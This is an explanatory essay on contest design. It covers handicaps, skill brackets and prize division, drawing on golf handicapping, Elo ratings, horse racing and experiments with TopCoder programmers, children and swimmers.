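Kirkegaard's model is an all-pay auction with a strong, a middle and a weak contestant, each of whom knows only their own value for the prize. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. A point costs the strong contestant 0.32, the middle one 1 and the weak one 0.7, but the weak one cannot score more than 4, perhaps for lack of time or money.

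If the weak contestant stays out, the middle one enters only if it values the prize above 80, which happens 40% of the time. A score of 4 would then beat the strong contestant 5% of the time and the middle one 62% of the time, so it would beat both about 3.1% of the time. For a weak contestant who values the prize at 100, that chance is worth 3.1, which is more than the 2.8 of effort it takes. Some weak contestants will therefore enter.

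Now the organiser handicaps the strong contestant, so that each point costs them 60% more. The middle contestant sees a better chance and enters 60% of the time instead of 40%. A score of 4 now beats the strong contestant slightly more often, 5.6% of the time, but beats the middle one only 44% of the time. The chance of beating both falls to 2.5%. Even to someone who values the prize at 100, that chance is worth only 2.5, which is less than the score's cost of 2.8. The weak contestant therefore stays out, and a handicap meant to help both of the others has taken away the small chance the weak one had.

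The result requires at least three contestants, because in this model a contestant who alone receives help always benefits. It also requires their values to be private. When everyone knows everyone's value, weaker contestants in an all-pay auction make no profit, so they have none to lose. Finally, low scores must take the weak contestant fairly little effort and high scores a great deal. If effort rose differently with score, the same handicap could lead them to compete instead of dropping out. In a version of the model that Kirkegaard solves completely, small preferences work more or less as intended, and only large ones can leave the weakest contestant worse off.

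Conversely, if the people who receive no help differ in skill, some of them may win more often after the organiser favours their rivals. For example, an organiser who gives every newcomer the same bonus may mostly help the most skilled newcomers and hurt the beginners who needed help most.

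## Setting handicaps in practice, and how contestants game them

The calculations in the last section assumed that the organiser knew what the prize was worth to each contestant. A real organiser has to estimate skill from past results, which the contestants partly control. If a bad result brings more help in later contests, some contestants will try less hard, and a few may lose on purpose.

### One golfer's handicap

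Most golfing countries now use the World Handicap System. Despite its name, a golf handicap is a head start in the sense used so far, because it takes a fixed number of strokes off a player's score.

The calculation begins by turning each round into a score differential, so that rounds on different courses become comparable. Hakaru's *Golf Handicap Calculator Guide* (2026) gives the formula:

differential = (adjusted gross score − course rating) × 113 / slope rating

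The adjusted gross score is the number of strokes the golfer took, with a limit on how much one disastrous hole can add. The course rating is the score an expert should make on that course. The slope rating measures how much harder the course is for an ordinary golfer than for an expert, and 113 is the standard value.

Golf Australia shows the record of an anonymous golfer who took 86 strokes in May 2025 on a course with a rating of 70 and a slope of 124. The differential for that round was (86 − 70) × 113 / 124, or 14.6. The golfer's previous round, of 82 strokes, had a differential of 10.9.

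The golfer's handicap index is the average of the best eight differentials from the latest 20 rounds, as Golf Monthly's *How Is World Golf Handicap Calculated?* explains. It rose from 6.7 to 6.9 after the round of 86. That round almost certainly didn't count, since its differential of 14.6 is far above the golfer's best eight. More likely, a good older round dropped out of the latest 20, and one about 1.6 strokes worse replaced it in the average.

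The last step converts the index into strokes for a particular course:

course handicap = index × slope rating / 113 + (course rating − par)

Par on this course was also 70, so an index of 6.7 gave a course handicap of 7.35. The R&A is one of golf's two governing bodies, and *Appendix C* of its rules recommends using 95% of the course handicap in individual events with a medium-sized field. The result rounds to 7 strokes, which matches the golfer's record and reduces the 86 to a net score of 79.

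The R&A adds that the fair percentage depends on the size of the field. A likely reason is that weaker golfers' scores vary more from day to day. The winner of a large field is usually someone having an exceptionally good day, and if everyone received their full allowance, that would too often be a weak golfer.

The index measures what a golfer can do on a good day. If a golfer's differentials follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 strokes, the best eight of 20 average 2.8 strokes better than that golfer's typical round.

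Newcomers can get an index after three rounds, but it may be badly wrong. In an example from the R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation*, a golfer returns after many years away and records differentials of 15.3, 15.2 and 16.6. The system takes the lowest and subtracts 2, which gives 13.2. The club's committee knows that the golfer had an index of about 8 as a junior, so it may lower the figure. A committee without that knowledge might give the golfer about five strokes too many.

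### Weights on horses and ratings in chess

The word "handicap" comes from hand in cap, a 17th-century British game in which an umpire set the odds between two bettors. By the mid-18th century, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, a handicap in horse racing was a race in which an umpire decided how much weight each horse should carry.

In British racing, an official handicapper rates each horse in pounds, so a horse rated 80 carries 10 pounds more than one rated 70 in the same race. The handicapper uses judgement to rate a horse from its past races, rather than a fixed formula. A horse usually has to run three times before it gets a rating. This keeps unknown horses out of handicap races, but it also gives a trainer three chances to hide how good a horse is.

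Chess uses a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, and many online games use something similar. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

*p*₁ = 10^(*R*₁/400) / (10^(*R*₁/400) + 10^(*R*₂/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. With a constant of 20, beating someone rated 200 points higher earns 15 points, and beating someone rated 200 points lower earns 5.

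The formula has the same form as the one for a lottery contest, with 10^(*R*/400) in place of effort. In this sense, a player with a 200-point lead is 3.2 times as strong as their opponent. In a lottery contest where skill multiplies effort, an organiser could therefore even the odds by multiplying the weaker contestant's effort by 3.2. Chess organisers rarely do anything like this and use ratings mainly to decide who plays whom.

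A golf differential compares a golfer with a course, so a golfer can earn a good one without beating anybody. An Elo rating depends only on results against other rated players. It adjusts quickly for a player whose rating is slightly wrong but slowly for a strong newcomer. Suppose a player starts at 1,500, deserves 2,000 and always faces opponents whose rating equals the player's current one. Even with a constant of 40, which international chess uses for new players, the player needs about 33 games on average to get within 100 points of the right rating. Elo ratings are therefore of little use in a contest that most people enter only once.

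### What handicaps did to performance

*Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) reports laboratory contests in which participants paid for the effort they chose. Some had higher costs, and in some contests the rules compensated them. The compensation significantly increased effort when the cost disadvantage was severe and reduced it when the disadvantage was slight. The first result fits the theory, and the second would too if the compensation far exceeded the disadvantage.

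Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2010) used an existing skill gap in *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*. They recruited 336 children aged 10 to 13 from two similar private schools in Barcelona, only one of which taught sudoku puzzles in maths lessons. Each child competed for a €7 book voucher against an anonymous child from the other school, trying to solve more small sudokus in 30 minutes. The children could stop at any time and draw pictures instead, so they could choose how much effort to make.

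Some of the untrained children got a head start of 8 or 20 solved sudokus. Others got a handicap that counted each sudoku they solved as 1.5 or 2. The table shows the average number the children actually solved.

| Rule | Trained children | Untrained children |
|---|---|---|
| No help, children unaware of the gap | 33.3 | 20.4 |
| No help, children aware of the gap | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Head start of 8 | 38.0 | 22.6 |
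| Head start of 20 | 35.4 | 27.0 |
| Each sudoku counts 1.5 times | 36.5 | 24.3 |
| Each sudoku counts twice | 37.7 | 22.1 |

Each group had only 23 to 32 children, and scores varied widely within groups, so almost none of the differences between rules within a school are statistically significant. There is no sign that free sudokus made the untrained children try less hard, as a head start would in a lottery contest.

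Calsamiglia and colleagues found clearer effects after adjusting for age, sex, school grades and a five-minute practice test. Help raised the untrained children's scores by about 4 sudokus, and the four kinds of help differed little. Among the trained children, the effect depended on ability. The estimates imply that a child who solved three sudokus in the practice test solved 3.7 more in the contest if the opponent had help, while a child who solved six, the most in that school, solved 1.7 fewer. This is odd, because the ablest children were the most certain to win against opponents without help, and so had the most room to try harder when their opponents had it.

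Without the help, untrained children would have won 23% of all possible pairings, and with it they would have won 51%. The winners' average score was 3% lower with the help, which could be due to chance, but within each school year it fell by a statistically significant 6% to 8%. An organiser who evens the odds this way therefore rewards slightly weaker performances.

The trained children thought the head starts were less fair than the weights, even though the weights gave their opponents more help in total. That could matter to an organiser who wants people to come back.

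*The Incentive Effects of Leveling the Playing Field* (Franke, 2011) compared how the same adult amateur golfers played in two kinds of tournament, one ranking them by total strokes and the other by strokes minus their handicaps. They played significantly better when handicaps counted. Because each golfer played under both rules, differences in who entered cannot easily explain the result.

Evidence from horse racing suggests that handicaps can lead to more interference between runners. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, studied 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, of which 60% were handicaps. The weights did make races more even, with favourites winning 27.5% of handicaps and 41.4% of other races. But stewards found 0.68% of runners in handicaps guilty of interfering with another horse, compared with 0.46% in other races. After adjustment for differences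 such as distance and prize money, the odds of an offence were 57% higher in handicaps.

Brown and Chowdhury explain this with a noisy tournament model, in which a close contest gives contestants more reason both to try harder and to hold a rival back.

A simpler explanation is that evenly matched horses run closer together and bump into each other more. But Brown and Chowdhury point out that bunching should affect the whole field, whereas horses with a good chance of winning committed most of the offences, especially in handicaps. They also left out cases that the stewards judged accidental. They call the remaining cases "sabotage", which is too strong a word for some of them. In one typical case, a jockey got a two-day suspension for careless riding after letting the horse drift to the right.

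The study doesn't measure effort, so it cannot show whether handicaps made jockeys or horses try harder. The problem it describes should not arise where contestants cannot interfere with their rivals, as in most innovation contests.

### Losing on purpose

Sandbagging means performing badly now to get a better handicap later. Suppose a golfer has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 20 today and a 50% chance of winning one worth 100 next month. Playing honestly is worth 10 + 50 = 60 on average. If losing on purpose today brings enough extra strokes to raise next month's chance to 65%, sandbagging is worth 65 on average, and the golfer also saves some effort.

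The trade-off depends on how the two prizes compare. If today's prize were worth 40 instead of 20, honest play would be worth 70 and sandbagging would no longer pay. The temptation is therefore greatest when many minor events feed into a handicap for one big event. (The same calculation applies to a contestant who is close to the boundary of an easier bracket.)

Honest and deliberate bad rounds look much the same, so it is hard to measure how common sandbagging is. The evidence from golf is mostly anecdotal. National Club Golfer reported in 2024 that every club seems to have a story about a pair who keep winning team events but never appear in individual ones. The team events were fourballs, in which the better of two partners' scores counts on each hole. Pairs could avoid the individual competitions that would have lowered their handicaps and still win team prizes. A rule change in April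 2024 allowed some fourball scores to count towards handicaps.

Golf's main defence is to count only the best scores. Suppose the golfer above whose differentials have a standard deviation of 3 strokes deliberately plays 10 of 20 rounds 10 strokes worse than usual. An index that averaged all 20 rounds would rise by 5 strokes. Because only the best eight count, the actual index rises by about 1.8, and playing even worse in the bad rounds would add nothing. One bad round in 20 raises it by only 0.1.

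The rules also limit how far an index can rise above its lowest value in roughly the past year. Beyond 3 strokes, further increases count only half, and the total rise cannot exceed 5. In one of the R&A's examples, a golfer has an index of 12.3 and a low of 10.6. The index can rise freely to 13.6 but can't pass 15.6 while that low applies. As a result, a golfer who really has got worse, perhaps through injury, gets too few strokes for a while.

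The system reacts quickly if a sandbagger plays well in the big event. According to Golf House Kentucky, a score at least 7 strokes better than expected from a player's index automatically triggers an extra reduction in that index. This can protect the next event, but the sandbagger may already have won the current one.

Other players and club committees can catch some of what the formula misses. The USGA, the other governing body, expects people who play with a golfer, or know how good the golfer is, to challenge a doubtful index. The threat of a penalty doesn't have to be very large to deter sandbagging. In the example with prizes of 20 and 100, the club might bar a sandbagger it catches from next month's event. Ignoring the saving in effort, sandbagging would then stop being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeded about 8%.

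An organiser can also make the later prize less tempting. The R&A's *Prizes* lets amateurs accept up to £700 or $1,000 in prize money, but only in competitions without handicaps. The R&A says this restriction is meant to reduce pressure on the handicap rules. It removes only part of the temptation, because the winner of a handicap competition can still accept prizes other than money up to the same value.

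### When winning today makes tomorrow harder

Even contestants who would never lose on purpose have less reason to try if a win counts against them next time. If two equally skilled people compete in two lottery contests with equal weights and a prize worth 100 in each, each person spends 25 per contest, for a combined total of 100.

If the organiser doubles the weight on the first contest's loser's effort in the second contest, the first winner has a one-third chance of winning again. In a weighted lottery contest between contestants who both value the prize at 100, one whose chance of winning is *p* expects a payoff of 100 × *p*². The first winner therefore expects 11.1 from the second contest and the loser expects 44.4. This makes winning the first contest worth 66.7 instead of 100, and each contestant spends a quarter of that, 16.7.

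The next table compares this with rules that favour the first winner.

| Weights in the second contest | Total effort, first contest | Total effort, second contest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser's effort counts double | 33.3 | 44.4 | 77.8 |
| Equal | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Winner's effort counts double | 66.7 | 44.4 | 111.1 |
| Winner's effort counts triple | 75.0 | 37.5 | 112.5 |

Favouring the winner makes the second contest less even, but it makes the first more valuable to win. A small bias raises effort in the first contest more than it reduces effort in the second, because effort changes very little near even odds. In this example, a weight of 3 is best, and with a much larger one, contestants would put hardly any effort into the second contest.

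The economist Margaret Meyer made this argument in 1992 about employees competing for promotion. As Chowdhury and colleagues summarise it, a firm may do best by biasing the final decision towards whoever did better earlier, but only to a limited extent. Favouring the early loser weakens competition in the first contest, and favouring the early winner too much discourages the early loser in the second.

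Meyer also found that such a bias can give the employer better information. If two employees each win one of two equal contests, the employer can't tell from the results who is better. If the second contest favours the winner of the first and the other employee still wins, that win is stronger evidence of ability than a win in an equal contest.

The example assumes equal skill. If the early winner is also much stronger, the second contest is already uneven, and favouring that person makes it more uneven. The organiser has to choose between rewarding the first result and evening up the second contest. A golf handicap evens up the next contest, since one good round can lower a player's index at once.

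Barbieri and Serena (2022), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, reach the opposite conclusion to Meyer's for a best-of-three contest with a single prize. They assume that each match is a lottery contest between equals.

With a prize of 100, a deciding third match is worth 25 to each player after subtracting their effort. In the second match, the leader either wins the 100 or goes on to a third match worth 25, so 75 is at stake. The other player can gain only the 25 from reaching the third match. The leader therefore wins the second match 75% of the time, and total effort over the contest averages 64.1.

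If the organiser counts the first-match loser's effort three times in the second match, both players become equally likely to win it. Total effort in the first match falls from 32.8 to 18.8, because winning it is worth less. But effort in the second rises from 18.8 to 25, and the players now need a third match half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which raises its average contribution from 12.5 to 25. The total rises to 68.8, and Barbieri and Serena prove that no other set of weights produces a higher one. Helping the early loser raises total effort here because a win for that player creates another match, whereas both contests in the earlier example take place regardless of who wins.

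Some organisers have to fix the advantages in advance, as when teams agree who will play at home. Barbieri and Serena show that favouring one player in the first match and the other in the second then produces more effort than treating them equally in every match, because it makes a deciding match more likely. The effort-maximising version of this rule gives the players unequal chances of winning overall, but the organiser can make the contest fair by tossing a coin to decide who is favoured first.

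## Separate brackets by skill

An organiser can sort contestants into brackets instead of adjusting scores, so that people compete only against others of similar skill. In TopCoder's programming contests, those above a certain rating compete in Division I, while newcomers and lower-rated contestants compete in Division II.

Splitting a field by skill makes rivals more alike, which tends to raise effort. It also leaves each contestant with fewer rivals and, unless the organiser finds more money, a smaller prize. These two changes can easily reduce effort by more than the closer competition raises it.

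### Four people and one budget

Suppose an organiser has 100 of prize money. A unit of effort costs 1 for each of two strong contestants and 2 for each of two weak ones. The organiser can hold one contest for all four or two contests with two contestants each and a prize of 50 in each. The pairs can be mixed (one strong and one weak contestant in each) or matched (strong against strong and weak against weak).

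| Arrangement | Lottery: total effort | Lottery: highest effort | All-pay: total effort | All-pay: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | 33.3 | 11.1 | 37.5 | 18.5 |
| Matched pairs | 37.5 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 34.2 |
| One contest | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |

If the organiser has to use pairs, matched ones are better. Matching raises total effort by 12.5% in the lottery contest and doubles it in the all-pay auction, the same gains as the best handicap produced for contestants with the same skill gap. But a single contest does better than matched pairs on both measures, because the two strong contestants compete for the whole 100 instead of half of it, and the weak ones do nothing. In the lottery contest, the strong contestants spend 25 each. A weak contestant has no reason to compete, because its first unit of effort would cost 2 and add only 2 to its expected winnings.

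Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2010), in *Splitting Tournaments*, prove that splitting a lottery contest never raises total effort if the prize money is fixed and each extra unit of effort is as hard for a contestant as the last. Once the brackets are set, the effort in each is proportional to its prize, so the organiser gets the most effort by giving all the money to the bracket that produces more effort per unit of prize money. Contestants in the other bracket then have nothing to compete for, and letting them into the funded bracket never lowers total effort.

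Brackets get more effort from weak contestants. In the lottery contest, the weak contestants exert 6.25 each in matched pairs and nothing in the single contest. An organiser who wants to maximise the lowest effort should give the weak pair the larger prize. With 66.7 for the weak pair and 33.3 for the strong pair, all four exert 8.3. Leuven and colleagues show that this arrangement gets more effort from the weak than a single contest does if the strong contestants' costs are less than 80% of the weak contestants' costs. In the example, it also reduces total effort from 50 in the single contest to 33.3, so a school might choose it, but a firm looking for one good design would not.

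Fu and Lu (2009), in *The beauty of bigness*, find that merging contests usually raises total effort, even when the contestants are equally skilled and the total number of prizes stays the same. Suppose that four people, each with a cost of 1, compete in two pairs, with one prize of 50 for each pair. Each person spends 12.5, for a total of 50. If all four instead enter one lottery contest with two prizes of 50, the organiser draws one winner, removes that person, and draws again from the other three. Each person then spends 14.6, for a total of 58.3.

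The gain depends on how the organiser picks the winners. Chowdhury and Kim (2017), in *Small, yet Beautiful*, show that the result reverses if the organiser chooses all the winners at once. One such rule draws two winners as a pair, with each pair's chance proportional to its combined effort. Part of a person's effort then helps whoever is paired with them, and total effort in the example drops to 25.

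### When the groups are larger

The benefit of sorting by skill depends on group size. In the Moldovanu–Sela model, contestants do not know exactly how good their rivals are. If the burden of competing is proportional to performance, total effort in this model equals the prize times the average skill of the second-strongest entrant.

Suppose ten people compete for 100 of prize money, and each person's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A single contest produces total effort of 81.8. The table shows what happens if the organiser splits both the people and the money equally. It assumes that contestants in a sorted bracket know the skill of the people ranked just outside it.

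| Arrangement | Total effort, random groups | Total effort, groups sorted by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Five groups of two, prizes of 20 | 33.3 | 45.5 |
| Two groups of five, prizes of 50 | 66.7 | 59.1 |

Sorting helps when people compete in pairs, because a strong person in a random pair often has a weak opponent. In a random group of five, a strong person probably has at least one strong rival already, so sorting adds little competition at the top. Sorting also gives half the money to a bracket of less skilled people, who produce fewer points for the same cost.

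The organiser can fix this by giving the upper bracket more of the prize money. With two brackets of five, sorting by skill produces more total effort than random grouping if the upper bracket gets more than two-thirds of the money. If it gets three-quarters, total effort is 70.5, which is still less than in the single contest.

Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, confirm that a single contest maximises total effort in this model. But to maximise the highest effort when there are enough contestants, the organiser should split them into two divisions whose winners meet in a final. The divisions are formed without regard to skill, so they are not skill brackets. The final lets the organiser keep the prize money together instead of paying two winners. If effort becomes steeply harder to increase, splitting can also raise total effort, because it is easier for many people to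 try moderately hard than for a few to try extremely hard.

### More rivals in a TopCoder room

Boudreau and colleagues tested how programmers respond to the number of rivals, using 755 TopCoder contests held from 2005 to 2007. The 2,775 programmers were all in Division I. In each contest, 15 to 20 people in a virtual room had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The top two in each room won cash prizes averaging $110.

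The way TopCoder set up rooms created a natural experiment. It assigned people to rooms at random and opened as few rooms as it could without putting more than 20 people in one. 400 programmers would fill 20 rooms, but one more would require a 21st room and lower the average to about 19 people. The size of a room therefore had little to do with how popular an event was or how good its entrants were.

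Boudreau and colleagues estimated how programmers' scores changed when a room had 19 people instead of 17. The least skilled scored about the same, those with intermediate skill scored lower, and only about the top 5% scored higher. The Moldovanu–Sela model predicts this pattern, and Boudreau and colleagues found it without building the model into their estimate.

They found a similar pattern in 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between room sizes. The other three, which start from rooms of 18 or 19, showed hardly any effect. The comparisons overlap, so they are not 12 separate confirmations. The results also cover a narrow range of room sizes and do not show what would happen in a contest of five people or 500.

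### Simulated brackets

Boudreau and colleagues fitted the Moldovanu–Sela model to the same scores and used it to simulate changes that TopCoder had not tried. The numbers that follow are model estimates, not measured results.

Increasing the room size from 14 to 25 lowers the average score by 41 points and raises the highest score by 386. Larger rooms also mean fewer rooms, so the organiser awards fewer prizes. If the organiser uses the savings to make each prize bigger, the average score instead rises by 113 points and the highest score by 1,096.

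Next, they split Division I into two, three or four equal-sized brackets. Scores rise near the top of each new bracket and fall near the bottom. People at the top of a lower bracket can realistically win a prize because they no longer have to beat those above the boundary, while people at the bottom of an upper bracket no longer have weaker competitors to stay ahead of. With four brackets, the best programmers in the lowest bracket gain 268 points and the best in the highest gain about 1,500.

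They also varied how the prize money was split between the two brackets. Giving the upper bracket seven times as much as the lower one, instead of an equal amount, changes the results as follows.

| Bracket | Change in average score | Change in highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | +121 | +1,226 |
| Lower | −73 | −330 |

The average over both brackets rises by 24 points without extra spending. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that achieving the same rise in the highest score through larger prizes alone would take at least 66% more money. As in the example with ten people, money affects scores more in the bracket where people can turn effort into points more easily.

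The largest of these numbers cannot be right. The three problems in a contest were usually worth 250, 500 and 1,000 points, so the maximum was 1,750, and the highest score in the data was 1,722. Nobody who scores more than 250 can gain another 1,500. The model has no upper limit on scores, so the direction of these changes is more believable than their size.

Another problem is that programmers competed for more than money. The model fits the data best if a programmer with no chance of a prize still scores 138 points, and if finishing tenth instead of eleventh is worth 37% as much as winning. Tenth place paid nothing, so programmers presumably cared about their rating and reputation too. An organiser can move prize money between brackets, but probably can't move the prestige of finishing in the top ten of Division I.

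Large platforms can use brackets more easily than small ones. TopCoder events typically had several hundred entrants, already divided into about 21 rooms. Sorting those rooms by skill would change who competes against whom without reducing the number of rivals or the prize in each room. Splitting a competition with 20 entrants and one prize would leave each bracket with fewer rivals and a smaller prize. Boudreau and colleagues add that an upper division lets a platform stay open to anyone without large numbers of beginners changing the competition at the top.

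### Just above and just below the boundary

According to the simulations, a programmer at the bottom of an upper bracket should do worse than an equally skilled one at the top of a lower bracket. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* (Heite, Hoisl and Widmann, 2025) tested this with 1,677 programmers in 38 TopCoder matches, comparing people on either side of the rating boundary between divisions. Someone just above the boundary has nearly the same skill as someone just below it but faces much stronger rivals.

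Performance was about 20% lower on the stronger side. The difference was larger for women than for men, and for experienced programmers than for newer ones. Experienced programmers may be better at judging when they have no chance, which could explain their larger difference, although one might expect experience to make people harder to intimidate.

It is less clear that the programmers above the boundary were trying less hard. The 2025 paper describes the effect as a reduction in effort. But a 2018 version, which put the difference at 17%, concluded that lower effort could not explain it. That version attributed the difference to choking under pressure and a decision to take bigger risks. A project summary in the Max Planck Institute's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* gives a figure of 22% and also rules out lower effort. All these estimates come from the same 38 matches, so they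 do not independently confirm the direction of the effect.

*Performance in Contests* (Heite, Hoisl and Lakhani, 2019) added a laboratory experiment with 69 people, which gave the opposite result. Participants of medium ability did better in a group with stronger rivals than in one with weaker rivals. Confident participants did better among stronger rivals, while unconfident ones did worse. With so few participants, this difference is only suggestive, but it could explain why the same bracket boundary helps some people and hurts others.

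### Swimmers who move up an age group

American swimming clubs provide a much larger test. Swimmers compete for ribbons and medals in age groups: 10 and under, 11 to 12, and 13 to 14. They move up on their 11th or 13th birthday, even in the middle of a season. Bottan and Bernhardt (2024), in *Small Fish in a Big Pool*, compared each swimmer's times in the same events in the month before and the month after moving up. They had data on 39,750 swimmers who turned 11 and 45,439 who turned 13.

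The new rivals were on average 15% faster at age 11 and 7.5% faster at age 13. The swimmers slowed by an average of about 0.3% at both ages. That is a small change, but in 100-yard freestyle competitions with at least 20 swimmers, it was larger than the gap between third and fourth place about 30% of the time.

Faster opponents are unlikely to explain the slowdown, because organisers put swimmers with similar previous times in the same heat. A swimmer who has just turned 11 still races against people of about their own speed, and the main change is the group in which officials rank them. Birthdays themselves are not the cause either, because swimmers showed no slowdown when they turned 10, 12 or 14 and stayed in the same group.

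Bottan and Bernhardt argue that the swimmers slowed down because they were disheartened, not because they had calculated that a medal was no longer worth the effort. If they had made that calculation, they should have slowed down most in their best strokes, where they had the most to lose, but they slowed down about equally in all strokes. The fastest swimmers' medal chances also fell the most, yet they slowed down no more than those in the middle.

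This is good evidence against a precise calculation, but it does not rule out a role for prizes. The slowest third of swimmers, who had little chance of a medal in either group, did not slow down. Swimmers might also have trained less after moving up, which would affect every stroke, but that would take time to show in their results, and the slowdown appeared immediately.

The study probably underestimates the effect, because it includes only swimmers who competed both before and after their birthday, which leaves out anyone discouraged enough to stop competing. An organiser who wants people to come back should also count the people who quit.

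### Where to put the boundary

The people just above any boundary would have done better just below it. Adding brackets makes each one more even but puts more people close to a boundary. Boudreau and colleagues judge that TopCoder's two divisions may be close to the best choice if the company wants to keep both average and top programmers interested.

The best place for a boundary is usually a gap in skill. Suppose that five people know each other's skill and would value a prize of 100 at 100, 95, 90, 30 and 28. The organiser runs two all-pay auctions, each with a prize of 50. If the top three compete in the upper bracket and the other two in the lower one, total effort is 46.3 in the upper bracket and 13.5 in the lower. If the organiser moves the third-strongest person to the lower bracket, effort in the upper bracket stays at 46.3, because that person made no effort there. But effort in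 the lower bracket falls to 10, because that person is so far ahead of the other two.

The same thing can happen by accident when a strong newcomer has no rating yet. TopCoder puts all newcomers in its lower division, which protects beginners from the experts in Division I but not from an expert who has just signed up.

A boundary based on age or years of experience avoids some of these problems, because losing on purpose doesn't change either one, but it sorts people by skill only roughly. A boundary based on ratings is more accurate but easier to manipulate. Boudreau and colleagues saw no reason for anyone to lose on purpose at TopCoder, because low-rated members got no special rewards. A lower bracket with substantial prizes would give people a reason to do so.

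Organisers can also let people move between brackets, as football leagues do. *Promotion and demotion contests* points out that dividing a fixed prize among groups makes effort more even without necessarily raising total effort. Promotion and demotion add an incentive for people near a boundary, who can earn or lose a place in the upper bracket. The paper's experiments support this when the groups are close in ability. If the gap is large, people in the lower bracket have little hope of staying up after a promotion.

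Promotion also has to be worth having. In the example with four people, each member of the strong pair has an expected payoff of 12.5 when both prizes are 50. If one of them could join the two weak contestants instead, that person's payoff would rise to 18, so demotion would be a reward.

### When entrants choose their own bracket

Some organisers let people choose their bracket, perhaps because they have no reliable ratings. Leuven and colleagues model contestants who pick a bracket, see who else is in it, and then decide how hard to try. With the same two strong and two weak contestants, the strong ones stay in the upper bracket only if it has at least 59 of the 100 in prize money. The weak ones have no reason to join them however the money is divided, because they would make no profit there.

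If the contestants are closer in skill, they may sort themselves into the wrong contests, with the weak competing for the larger prize. Suppose that effort costs the weak contestants only 10% more than the strong ones, and the prizes are 60 and 40. It is an equilibrium for the strong pair to compete for 60 and the weak pair for 40, but the reverse is also an equilibrium. If the weak pair is already competing for 60, each strong contestant expects a payoff of 10 from staying in the contest for 40 and only 8.4 from moving, because moving means facing two opponents instead of one.

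A bigger prize may fail to attract the best contestants. Azmat and Möller (2018), in *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests*, find that the strong contestants all choose the contest with the larger prize only if there are few of them. As their number rises, some choose an easier contest with a smaller prize. Morgan, Sisak and Várdy (2018), in *The Ponds Dilemma*, show that more able contestants are not always more likely to enter the bigger contest, and that raising its prizes can lower the average ability of its entrants.

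In practice, contestants seem to sort themselves by skill, but imperfectly. Leuven and colleagues describe a field experiment in which first-year economics students in Amsterdam could compete for €5,000, €3,000 or €1,000. In each group, the student with the best score in a microeconomics exam won the prize. Students with better school mathematics grades were more likely to choose the larger prizes, but some strong students chose a smaller one and some weak students chose a larger one.

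People also differ in how much they like competing. In a trial described by Innovation Growth Lab, Boudreau and Lakhani had 516 TopCoder programmers work on a difficult problem for ten days in groups of 20. They grouped together programmers who said they preferred competition to cooperation, and assigned others of the same skill to groups regardless of preference.

The programmers who preferred competition scored about twice as high, because they worked more hours. Offering a group a $1,000 cash prize had about as large an effect. Sorting people by skill changed performance by only about 5%, and the benefit required cash prizes.

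The two sets of groups contained different people, and those who like competing might have worked just as hard in any group, so the doubling doesn't show that moving someone into a group of keen competitors would double that person's effort. The trial does suggest that an organiser with limited places should ask about willingness to compete as well as skill, because a slightly less able programmer who wants to compete may contribute more than a better one who would rather not.

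## Dividing the prize money among unequal contestants

An organiser who keeps everyone in one contest and scores them all the same way can still affect how hard they try by changing how the prize money is divided. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. As Moldovanu and Sela point out, Galton never said what the organiser was trying to achieve, so his answer was somewhat arbitrary.

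### One prize or several

Moldovanu and Sela prove that a single prize produces the most total effort when contestants know only their own skill and each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last. A second prize would encourage weak and middling entrants, but under these conditions the best entrants would reduce their effort by more than the others increased theirs.

In the earlier example, five entrants have skill spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the organiser replaces one prize of 100 with two prizes of 50, everyone with a skill below 0.75 performs better and everyone above it performs worse. An entrant with skill 0.5 goes from 2.5 points to 5.6, while one with skill 1 drops from 80 to 30. On average, total effort falls from 66.7 to 50 and the highest effort from 40 to 23.3.

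Several prizes can be better than one if effort gets harder and harder to increase. The strongest entrants then find their last few points very hard to gain, so a smaller incentive lowers their scores only slightly, while middling entrants can still add points easily. If difficulty in the example rises with the square of performance, the best division between two prizes is 80 and 20, but it raises total effort by only 1%. If difficulty rises with the cube, the best division is close to equal and the gain is about 5%.

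These results assume that contestants choose only how hard to work. *Choosing your own luck* also lets them choose how much risk to take, and finds that a single prize then produces the most effort whatever the shape of the cost curve.

### Why earlier results disagreed

Economists had reached different conclusions about prizes in models where contestants know they are equally skilled. With constant costs per unit of effort, they found that the division didn't matter as long as the last-placed contestant got nothing. With rising costs, it was best to give equal prizes to everyone except the last. In *The effect of competition in contests*, Baranski and Goel (2025) explain both sets of results with one model, an all-pay auction in which each contestant is one of a limited number of types.

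When all the contestants are equal and know it, their efforts together cost them as much, on average, as the whole prize fund, however the organiser divides it. More unequal prizes only make the costs more uneven across contestants. This has no effect on total effort if every unit of effort costs the same, but it lowers the total if each unit costs more than the last. If an effort of *e* costs *e*², for instance, two people who each bear a cost of 50 produce 14.1 units in total, while one person who bears a cost of 100 produces only 10.

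When contestants know only their own skill, strong contestants keep some of the prize money as profit, and how the money is divided affects how much they keep. Suppose six people compete, a unit of effort costs 1 for a strong contestant and 2 for a weak one, and nobody knows the others' types. Baranski and Goel's formula gives the change in total effort when the organiser adds 1 to a given prize.

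| Prize | If 20% of people are weak | If 70% of people are weak |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1.00 | +0.79 |
| Second | +0.98 | +0.47 |
| Third | +0.87 | +0.35 |
| Fourth | +0.46 | +0.42 |
| Fifth | −0.16 | +0.48 |

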